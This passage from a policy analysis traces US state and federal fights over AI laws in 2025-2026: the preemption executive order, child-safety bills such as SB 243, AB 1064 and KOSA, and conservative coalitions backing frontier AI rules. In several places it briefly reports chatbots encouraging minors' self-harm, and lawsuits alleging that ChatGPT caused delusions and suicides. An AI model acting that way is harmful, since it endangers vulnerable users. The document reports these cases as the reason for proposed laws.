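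Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie's employer, credited the coalition. The coalition probably deserves some credit, but members of the armed services committees in both chambers had also resisted. They had their own reason to keep an unrelated dispute out of a bill that had to pass, and might have done so with much less outside pressure. No senator had to vote on the question this time, so there is no vote count to show where senators stood.

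### What the coalition could not stop

The White House was already drafting an executive order that would penalise states for their AI laws. The draft leaked on November 19, while Congress was still negotiating the defence bill, and Trump signed the final order on December 11. The coalition had won twice because changing the law required Congress's agreement, but the president could sign an order without it.

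An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the text, which instead puts pressure on the states:

- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and deny those states the part of their BEAD money not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allows.
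- Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission must examine whether their existing powers could override some state laws.
- White House advisers must draft a preemption law for Congress.

The order's exemption for child-safety laws limits what the advisers may propose to Congress, but does not restrict the task force or the conditions on funding. In August 2026 the Justice Department supported Elon Musk's xAI in a lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Artists received less protection in the order's text, which says that a national framework should respect copyright but does not exempt laws on voice and likeness.

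The administration has carried out the order unevenly. In late April 2026, the Commerce Department's list was more than a month overdue (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). About $21 billion of the broadband money remained in September, when the agency in charge said further guidance on non-deployment uses would not come right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). While they waited, states that hoped for a share had reason to be cautious.

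Colorado's 2024 act against discrimination by algorithms in decisions such as hiring and lending was the only state AI law the order mentioned. xAI sued over the act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that legislators had repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination by July.

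Federal pressure was only one reason Colorado narrowed its AI law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes an earlier special session at which legislators failed to agree on changes and postponed the law instead. Governor Jared Polis then brought companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and schools together to negotiate a replacement. The order and the lawsuit probably strengthened the side that already wanted a weaker law.

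A national coalition is badly placed to resist this kind of pressure because it has to defend each law separately, in a state where many of its members may have little influence. A privacy lawyer told Stateline that he expected states to concentrate on narrower subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes and children's chatbots. Legislators in Tennessee, Blackburn's state, had already moved in that direction in the spring, when they gutted their frontier AI bill.

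## When do child-safety groups stay with AI safety advocates, and when do they leave?

Child-safety groups have stayed with AI safety advocates mostly when both were defending state laws against Congress or the White House. The two usually work separately on new laws. Child-safety groups want rules for the products children use, and to get them they have abandoned a bill close to passage and made a deal with an AI company.

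### What the groups want

Child-safety groups' bills usually contain some mix of four demands. Age checks would identify which of a company's users are children. Limits on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or lover, would stop these programs from encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations with a minor. A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm from the design of its products, such as endless feeds. A right to sue would let families enforce these rules themselves.

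Families can lose the right to sue in court through a platform's terms of service. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a November hearing on Roblox, a gaming platform, where Senator Josh Hawley complained that the company's terms force abused children into private arbitration. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin had just introduced a bill to stop this. Roblox replied that a company's legal position on arbitration does not reflect its safety record.

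Child-safety rules and frontier-model rules cover different companies and dangers, so neither can replace the other. A start-up that builds a romantic chatbot on another company's model would have to follow child-safety rules, but would be far too small for the main duties in California's SB 53 to apply. A frontier developer could pass an audit for biological-weapons risks and still sell a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

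The GUARD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is one of the strictest chatbot bills in Congress. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages.

### What they bring to a coalition

Bereaved parents are persuasive witnesses in AI politics. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, testified at several hearings for a California bill, according to Sen. Steve Padilla's office. When a Senate committee voted on children's bills in August 2026, parents held up pictures of their dead children (Liu, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, 2026). In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety* (2026), a release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the sponsors of the main bill called its approval a victory for "courageous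 families."

These groups also bring support from both parties. Moms for Liberty, which campaigns to remove race and LGBTQ themes from schools, has joined the American Federation of Teachers in opposing children's access to chatbots. No frontier bill has an alliance quite like this one. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, said the two groups "haven't gotten along on almost anything" else (Jones, 2026, *Conservative group, teacher's union team up on chatbots*).

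AI safety groups have tried to share in this support. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute organised a "Pro-Human Assembly" in which Garcia, Weingarten, Blackburn and Steve Bannon agreed to take part, along with a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*). But speaking at a rally does not commit anyone to supporting a bill. Garcia also told Curi that she wanted action on social media as well as AI.

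### California's two chatbot bills

In 2025 California legislators considered two bills on companion chatbots. Padilla's SB 243 at first looked fairly demanding. *SB 243*, an Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version, describes a bill that would have required companies to take steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Companies would also have had to report to the state on users' suicidal thoughts and undergo regular outside audits. California's academy of child psychiatrists supported the bill, and technology trade groups opposed it.

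Legislators weakened the bill shortly before the final votes. The last floor analysis, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), says that Assembly amendments "significantly narrow" the bill's requirements and exempt some products. The enacted law omits the audits and the rule on unpredictable rewards.

On September 7, three days after the latest amendments, child-safety advocates began to withdraw their support for SB 243. Tech Oversight's *SB 243 Remove Support* (2025), a letter to Padilla, objects to four changes and warns that the new text could limit people's ways of getting redress and give parents "a false sense of protection". Common Sense Media and the state branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA),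 a trade group that had opposed the bill, came to support the amended version, saying it would protect children without "an overbroad ban on AI products", CalMatters (2025) reported.

Despite the departures, the Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 on September 10, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it the next month.

The groups that left had another bill to support, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual exchanges. Common Sense Media co-sponsored it, and its *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* lists paediatricians, the California Catholic Conference and the state's attorney general among the bill's other supporters.

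The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) records that Senate amendments narrowed this bill too, removing several provisions that opponents disliked and limiting it to companion chatbots. Child-safety groups continued to support it, presumably because it still contained their core demand, the central ban.

In a joint letter asking for a veto of AB 1064, CCIA (2025) and other organisations thanked legislators for the amendments but still called the definitions vague and the standard for what a company should know unreasonable. The state could have sought $25,000 for each violation, according to Newsday. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, saying it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these tools. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* points out that trade groups had argued much the same in advertisements and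 letters.

Newsom's objection had some force, because developers cannot guarantee what a chatbot will say in every conversation, and a cautious company might well have shut minors out. Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses, as Axios reported in *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). She and Common Sense Media wanted to know what the governor would sign instead.

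Neither SB 243 nor AB 1064 dealt with frontier models, but the episode is useful to anyone who wants child-safety groups as allies. Supporters of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act accepted heavy cuts and treated the resulting laws as first steps. The child-safety groups would not do that with SB 243. They may have feared that a weak law would become the model for other states, but they were also freer to be strict while AB 1064 was still pending.

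### Common Sense Media's agreement with OpenAI

Three months after the veto, Common Sense Media partnered with OpenAI, which had lobbied against AB 1064. Each had been preparing its own ballot measure, a proposed law that Californians would vote on directly. On January 9, 2026, they dropped both and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* gives the main terms. Companies would have to identify young users, block emotional manipulation and advertising aimed at children, give parents more control, and undergo independent safety audits every year. The attorney general would enforce the law. These terms seem milder than AB 1064's ban, though the audits went beyond what SB 243 ended up requiring.

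Padilla objected that the measure would put its rules into the state constitution, where they would be hard to revise as the technology changed. He and Bauer-Kahan welcomed the cooperation but insisted that the legislature still had a role. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was candid about the company's motives, saying that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, whose trust OpenAI needed. At the time, several lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had caused delusions or, in four cases, driven people to suicide.

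Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, defended the agreement by saying he was interested in any strategy or combination of strategies that got protections for children into law. He also cited polling showing overwhelming support among California voters of all parties. Going directly to the voters after a veto was sensible, and a measure OpenAI supported would face a less expensive opposing campaign.

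When the partners announced the measure, they still had to collect signatures to put it on the November 2026 ballot, and Lehane expected to start in February. The agreement is therefore better evidence of what Common Sense Media would accept than of what California would adopt.

The agreement did not quite take Common Sense Media out of the AI safety coalition. The announced terms did not require the group to give up its support for frontier rules, and in September 2026 it signed the letter asking the Senate for mandatory audits of advanced models. But the agreement showed that an AI company could give a major child-safety group much of what it wanted without conceding anything on catastrophic risk.

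### The dispute over duty of care

The main federal bill for these groups is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote mostly with social media in mind. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024 as part of a package, but the House did not pass it. Its sponsors have since reintroduced it with 76 co-sponsors.

In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 bills into a rival bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, and approved it on a party-line vote. One of the 12, the SAFE BOTs Act, would make companies tell children that a chatbot is an AI system and suggest a break after three hours, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. The committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, then reached a compromise with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone. The House passed the compromise bill on June 29 by 267 votes to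 117, 11 more than the two thirds that its fast procedure required.

The two chambers disagree mainly about the duty of care. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that the Senate's KOSA would oblige platforms to prevent a long list of harms, including eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use. The House bill would require only "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception. Under KOSA, a family might argue that a company should have changed a feed that kept their daughter awake every night. The House bill would make the company offer controls to limit such features, but would not impose a general duty to design them safely.

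The choice of standard could also affect lawsuits that families have already brought. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, thought the House bill would help companies get cases dismissed, including ones like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. Pallone answered that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling", and that states could still impose their own duty of care (Roll Call, 2026, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*). That would mostly protect state laws, but in an ordinary negligence case a company could still cite its compliance with federal law as evidence that it had behaved reasonably.

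Child-safety advocates were divided over the House bill. Fifteen children's and medical groups wrote in support of it, while the National Center on Sexual Exploitation hosted a briefing for the bill's critics. Parents at a rally in May had asked for the Senate version, according to The Washington Times (2026). Blackburn and Blumenthal called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026).

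### The White House offer of June 2026

While the House was finishing its bill, the White House offered to support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act (a bill on the use of people's voices and likenesses) and age verification if Congress would preempt some state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that the preemption would last three years. Blackburn, whose withdrawal had ended the 2025 compromise and its exemptions for child-safety laws, was now the chief negotiator in the Senate.

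The offer was a national side deal. Child-safety groups would get the law they had wanted for years if they stopped helping other groups defend state AI laws.

In the second week of June, White House officials met three conservative groups (the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Ethics and Public Policy Center and the American Principles Project) and RAINN, which supports victims of sexual violence. They also met companies, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. A mother who had lost her child told Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, that it was "devastating" that the White House had not included survivor parents in its talks.

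Mitchell's sources described five points that officials presented to the groups. Two concerned preemption and went well beyond state laws that conflicted with the new federal ones. They would have overridden all state protections on social media, including age verification and parental consent, along with state versions of the GUARD Act. A White House official said the meeting was preliminary and the administration had no position on the proposals. Blackburn's office promised that there would be no "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety".

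The groups' reluctance makes sense if they thought the broader version might prevail, since they would have given up existing child-safety laws to get new ones. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that he and his colleagues would oppose any bill that preempted more than it protected. He did not rule out preemption limited to the subjects the federal law covered. Other groups withheld their endorsements until they could read the text.

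Some advocates grew more suspicious because Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition to the package, which would have limited state laws and shifted some responsibility for children's safety to Apple's and Google's app stores. One advocate who had worked on KOSA said a version Meta could accept was probably one to avoid. Tech Oversight's *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* (2026) accused the company of trying to add "poison pills" to the bill.

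Garcia refused to accept "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good version of KOSA. "We don't trade lives," she told Curi in September, adding that parents of social media victims felt the same way. Cantwell, who supports KOSA, also saw no need to tie it to "bad AI policy", according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports two difficulties besides the groups' resistance: White House factions disagreed about how much state law to preempt, and the House and Senate remained far apart on children's safety. Some supporters of preemption also disliked the trade. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "Pyrrhic victory" that would sacrifice Americans' freedom to speak online.

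Blackburn and Ted Cruz took the package to President Trump on July 20, but he did not give it a final endorsement (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). On August 5 Cruz's Commerce Committee approved KOSA separately from the package by voice vote. KOSA had still not become law when Congress returned after the November election. By then senators were hoping to use the annual defence bill to pass a narrower measure, which would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that had knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp reported on November 17 that this measure was part of a broad amendment to the Senate's version of the bill. Preemption was still unsettled in early December.

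AI safety advocates therefore kept most of their child-safety allies in the fight over state laws, partly because of how the White House designed its offer. An offer that spared every state law on children and overrode only the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would have tempted those allies much more, and Cochrane's remarks suggest that some groups might have considered it.

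### Objections to age checks

Civil liberties groups oppose much of what child-safety groups want. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that a company can't give minors special treatment without finding out who is a minor, so everyone will have to prove their age. Joe Mullin of the EFF acknowledges in Techdirt that KOSA's text says it doesn't require age verification, but he expects companies to verify ages anyway to avoid liability. Adults would then have to hand over identity documents or have their faces scanned to read lawful material, and the companies would hold more sensitive data.

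Other critics fear censorship. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Liu that KOSA would let the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat who writes children's privacy laws, worries that officials could use it against LGBTQ young people (*Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026).

Supporters reply that they want to regulate products, not opinions. *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* (2026), by CCDH, a group that studies online harm, traces many of the dangers to how companies design their services. Age checks are also popular. In a poll for the American Principles Project, which campaigns for them, 81 per cent of Americans supported age verification for pornography sites and 83 per cent for app stores. Some companies already check ages. Roblox, for example, requires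 an age check for anyone who wants to chat.

The reply about design is convincing for endless scrolling, which a regulator can judge without reading any posts. It is weaker for depression or eating disorders, because a platform may remove discussions of them to avoid lawsuits. On privacy, Mullin's argument about incentives is persuasive, and it applies even more directly to chatbots. The GUARD Act would require age checks, and the OpenAI ballot measure would have made companies identify young users.

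Frontier rules raise none of these problems, because an auditor can test a model for dangerous abilities without knowing who uses it. An AI safety group that backs age checks therefore takes on opponents it could have avoided.

### Should one bill cover both subjects?

Combining child safety and frontier rules in one bill has not yet clearly helped either. California enacted SB 53 and SB 243 as separate laws within weeks of each other. If legislators had put SB 53's safety rules into AB 1064, Newsom might have vetoed them along with the chatbot ban he objected to. The Senate Commerce Committee was so determined to keep KOSA simple that one senator withdrew a mild amendment about mental health advertising.

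Bills that combine child safety with AI safety have struggled. In December 2025 Blackburn proposed a national framework that included KOSA, a duty of care for AI developers and limits on state AI laws. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* suggested that this would test Democrats such as Blumenthal, who might have to explain why they were passing up a chance to enact KOSA. But Blumenthal kept promoting KOSA separately, and by June he was warning against an alliance between the White House and large technology companies. In Utah, HB 286 covered both child-protection and public-safety plans for frontier developers. Although HB 286 covered children, the White House still pressed Republican allies in the state over AI laws, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

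The two movements have had more success when they wrote separate bills and jointly opposed preemption, though these few cases can't prove that a combined bill would always fail. AI safety advocates have good reason to want one, since legislators find it harder to vote against a bill that bereaved parents support than against an audit requirement. But children's bills can already pass a chamber without frontier rules, so their supporters have little reason to take on the extra opponents those rules would attract. If Cantwell becomes chair of the Commerce Committee in January, she will be well placed to keep KOSA separate from any wider deal on AI.

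## How lasting is the support of populist and religious conservatives?

Conservative activists who want controls on advanced AI have mostly held their position, even when President Trump ridiculed it. Republican legislators have yielded more easily to White House pressure, and some family groups would accept preemption if Congress offered enough protection in return. These groups object to different things about AI, so different offers might win them over or draw them away.

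### Why conservatives distrust AI

Distrust of large technology companies is the motive populist and religious conservatives share most widely. Steve Bannon calls the companies' leaders "Broligarchs", and told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that the White House technology office was "basically captive" to them. Amy Kremer, a longtime Tea Party activist, chairs Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI. In The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*, she contrasts the lack of rules for AI with the many rules for selling a ham sandwich. Senator Josh Hawley is just as suspicious of the companies, and also thinks China should not be able "to leverage our own technology".

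Family groups have different concerns. Michael Toscano, who directs the technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, told Mitchell that "the goods of family and family life" needed care, while the industry treats AI as fragile. He proposed a federal working group on technology and the family, and a council where religious Americans could advise the White House. Janet Kelly, who runs a newer coalition called the Alliance for a Better Future, told Macias (2026, *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*) that she wants AI built on "American values, not just Silicon Valley values".

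Some religious objections are more fundamental than child safety. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, described an evangelical belief that God gave people a special place on Earth and "we are not to be superseded by anything else". But not all clergy want AI to slow down. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly". Jeff Grenell, a pastor who signed the letter, worried mainly that preachers and students would let AI think for them. Catholic leaders have been active on children's bills, and California's Catholic conference backed the chatbot ban that Governor Newsom vetoed.

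The fear of machines replacing people overlaps with these religious beliefs, but secular conservatives share it. Humans First uses the slogan that technology should serve humans, "not replace them". Bannon sees the danger as partly economic. He says AI is keeping people in their twenties out of administrative, managerial and junior technology jobs, and that Trump is losing young voters' support as a result.

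Defenders of states' powers have a narrower objection. The Republican governors who opposed the 2025 moratorium, including Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up the power to protect their own citizens. Allen also wants states to act, but to "throw sand in the gears" of AI companies. He might accept a strict federal law in place of state laws, which a governor defending state authority might reject.

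In the advocacy coalition framework, a belief about humanity's place in creation is about as deep as a core belief can be, so people who hold it are unlikely to give it up in a side deal. But the belief is a poor predictor of which laws they will support. A pastor who thinks superintelligence is blasphemous could support audits, a total ban or no law at all. Family groups have more specific demands, so they are easier to recruit as allies but also easier to satisfy with a separate deal.

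Tim Estes, a conservative AI entrepreneur who helped found the Alliance for a Better Future, told Mitchell that the populist, pro-family and national-security wings of Trump's coalition had joined forces on AI and represented more than 80 per cent of the president's base, but he offered no data. In May, Fortune (2026) reported a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing of AI models before release. The poll was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such testing. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how many of those voters would oppose a Republican over the issue.

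### Utah's HB 286

Utah was an early test of whether Republican legislators would pass a frontier AI law against the wishes of a Republican president. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once managed sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. Michael McKell, also a Republican, sponsored it in the state senate.

The text in Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a revised version from late January, resembles California's SB 53. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and earn at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to:

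- publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of property
- report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they used internally
- pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one

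The child-protection part had no equivalent in SB 53. A large developer would have needed a second plan if it ran a chatbot that had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. It would have had to assess the dangers to children and publish a summary before putting a new model into the chatbot. The bill counted a chatbot's behaviour as a child safety incident if the same behaviour by a human would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a child's death, injury or severe distress. It did not require age checks, so it avoided one of the main disputes over children's bills.

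Supporters presented the bill as conservative. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) pointed out that the bill created no new agency and gave trial lawyers no new right to sue on behalf of families. About a dozen child-safety organisations, led by Utah's Child First Policy Center, backed it, as did the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which had both worked on SB 53, hired lobbyists in Utah. Encode also commissioned a poll and used the results in mass text messages to voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026).

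A House committee approved the bill unanimously, but White House officials had been urging Fiefia to drop it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in mid-February that they had spoken with him several times over two weeks and suggested no changes that would make the bill acceptable. On February 12 they put their view in writing. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence that calls the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no legal reason.

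The Child First Policy Center responded with digital billboards in Salt Lake City telling David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, to stay away from Utah's bill, HB 286. The child-safety groups also wrote to legislative leaders that nothing in the bill conflicted with Republican priorities. A White House official replied that the administration had "never told a State that it cannot enact child safety protections", according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026). That statement was hard to reconcile with the administration's rejection of the whole bill, including its child-protection plans.

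On the House floor, Fiefia told colleagues about a teenager named Adam who, he said, had learned from a chatbot how to end his life. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, then moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside, and it never received a final vote (UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026)). House Speaker Mike Schultz said legislators would keep studying it and that he understood the administration's concerns. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state senate, but Utah News Dispatch also reported at the time that it was stuck on the House floor.

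The memo was probably decisive, since Utah legislators did not oppose AI rules in general. They kept advancing bills on companion chatbots and deepfakes while HB 286 stalled. The unanimous committee vote had carried little political risk because no member yet had to choose publicly between Fiefia and the White House.

Fiefia himself did not back down. On June 16 he joined 202 other state lawmakers to oppose the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act. A week later he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary for the state senate by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Voters may have had other reasons to prefer him, but defying the administration on AI evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters in his district against him.

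### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

While HB 286 was failing in Utah, the Future of Life Institute was assembling a much wider alliance. On March 4, 2026, it announced 33 principles for AI that activists and organisations had drafted at several workshops and approved at a meeting in New Orleans. The institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), lists Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck alongside Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders also signed. The organisations included the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America. The website for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations.

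The text addresses most of conservatives' concerns. It opposes a "race to replace" people as workers, caregivers and companions, and says AI should not supplant families and faith communities. Toscano welcomed the principles as an answer to what he called a "transhumanist project" by Silicon Valley and the federal government. A few principles are quite specific, such as those calling for labels on AI-generated content, no legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for certain harms.

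The principle on superintelligence is much less exact. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely, along with "strong public buy-in". The declaration does not define superintelligence, so a company could claim that its next model did not qualify. It also does not specify which scientists would count, how many must agree, or whether the public would show its consent through polls, a referendum or a vote in Congress.

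The drafters also left open who would provide the "independent oversight" they require for AI, and whether federal rules should displace state ones. They wanted everyone to share in the prosperity AI creates, but did not say whether that should happen through taxes, higher wages or cheaper products. Conservatives and progressives who signed would disagree sharply about some of these choices.

This vagueness very likely made agreement easier. The best evidence is a supplementary statement from the AFL-CIO union federation's Tech Institute, which supported only "the spirit" of the principles and added demands, including stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining. Many conservative signatories would have struggled to endorse those demands. But vagueness does not fully explain the agreement, because evangelicals, union leaders and AI researchers also signed a fairly explicit call for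 a ban, though it left the end date unclear.

A declaration like this helps people find one another and makes it acceptable for them to work together. It is of limited use to a legislator writing a bill, because two signatories could take opposite sides on preemption without violating any of the 33 principles.

### The letter of May 2026

In May, conservatives signed a letter organised by Humans First that urged Trump to support "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of dangerous frontier models before companies release them. More than 60 people signed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (May 18, 2026). About three dozen of them were church leaders (WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*).

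The signers compared AI to nuclear systems and aircraft, and warned of biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets. AI safety groups have much the same fears. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists two people from such groups, Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, as signatories alongside Bannon, Kremer and Toscano. Critics have used such connections to argue that Humans First is a conservative front for other people's ideas, as in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026).

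Government approval of models goes well beyond the state frontier laws, which let a company release a model once it has published the required documents. It also went beyond what anyone in the administration would accept. Axios reported that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. The signers tried to make it easy for Trump to agree by praising his "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" and directing their anger at "unelected elites" in the industry.

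The letter's signers did not get what they wanted. Within days, Fortune reported that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI. Still, the letter committed its signers to a clear demand for federal action, and showed that populists who had defended state laws in 2025 were willing to give the federal government considerable power over AI companies.

### The conservative case against regulation

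Other conservatives think these activists are helping to build the kind of bureaucracy that the right normally opposes. When Americans for Prosperity and other free-market groups asked for temporary preemption in January 2026, they made much the same case as supporters of the 2025 moratorium. One of their arguments, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, is awkward for populists because, if only large firms can absorb the cost of state rules, regulation protects the companies that populists dislike.

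Critics of the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee also said that rigid safety plans would impose technical burdens and slow innovation. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, told Mitchell that "big tech elites" should be accountable for AI, but that too much regulation could cause the US to lose the race with China.

Trump makes the argument about China more strongly. In September he claimed that any slowdown would waste the American lead, and questioned why company leaders would ask for rules that could cripple their own businesses. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks has described the alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials.

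The argument about small firms is weak against HB 286, whose main duties applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. It is stronger against the broader state laws on how businesses use AI. The argument about China is weak against a requirement to publish a safety plan, which would barely delay a new model. It is stronger against compulsory government approval, which could delay a model for months if the agency were slow or short of experts. The conservatives who signed the May letter did not explain how they would prevent such delays.

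### Who held firm in September 2026

On September 14, Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" and grouped it with climate change and the Russia investigation. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu argues that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and calls for safety as an attempt to take it from him. Any Republican who kept asking for controls would now seem to be disputing one of the president's personal grievances.

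The Future of Life Institute had scheduled its Pro-Human Assembly for the next day to support the declaration. Bannon was due to appear with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Other announced speakers included Senator Marsha Blackburn, Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. In a statement to Curi before the event, Bannon accused "the Oligarchs" of having "put the nation and mankind in jeopardy".

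Trump's remarks did not change Bannon's position. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on September 15 both men were warning that unchecked AI was dangerous and that Washington was acting too slowly. By the next day, Spokane Public Radio's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) had covered his split with the president. On September 16 the Institute for Family Studies signed the joint letter asking Senate leaders for compulsory audits and a federal law that left states free to go further. Hawley was also pressing for a vote on federal testing that month.

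Bannon and the Institute for Family Studies do not depend on Trump's endorsement for their positions. Bannon has his own audience, which he had been warning about AI for more than a year. A state legislator who needs a committee post, or a governor who needs federal money, has more to lose. This may be why activists held out despite many posts from the president, while leaders in the Utah House set a bill aside after a one-sentence memo.

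Blackburn is harder to classify. She told Mitchell in January that Trump had asked her to introduce her national AI framework, and that technology companies complained to her about it "every single day". She was trying to regulate the industry with the president's help, so agreeing to speak at the Assembly did not mean she had broken with him.

After the administration's tone on AI risk changed later in the autumn, conservatives could ask for safeguards without contradicting Trump so directly, which made their loyalty harder to judge. State laws remained a point of conflict. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of November that Fiefia, by then a senator-elect, was coming to Washington to debate whether states should keep writing AI rules.

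### The Alliance for a Better Future and the price of preemption

The Alliance for a Better Future grew out of a group chat on the messaging app Signal. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, recalls in *Fighting for a Better Future* that a small group of conservatives used the chat to organise against the 2025 moratorium. They met that September to agree on a strategy for the next fight and adopted the slogan "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress could override state AI laws only if it passed robust protections for families, workers and communities.

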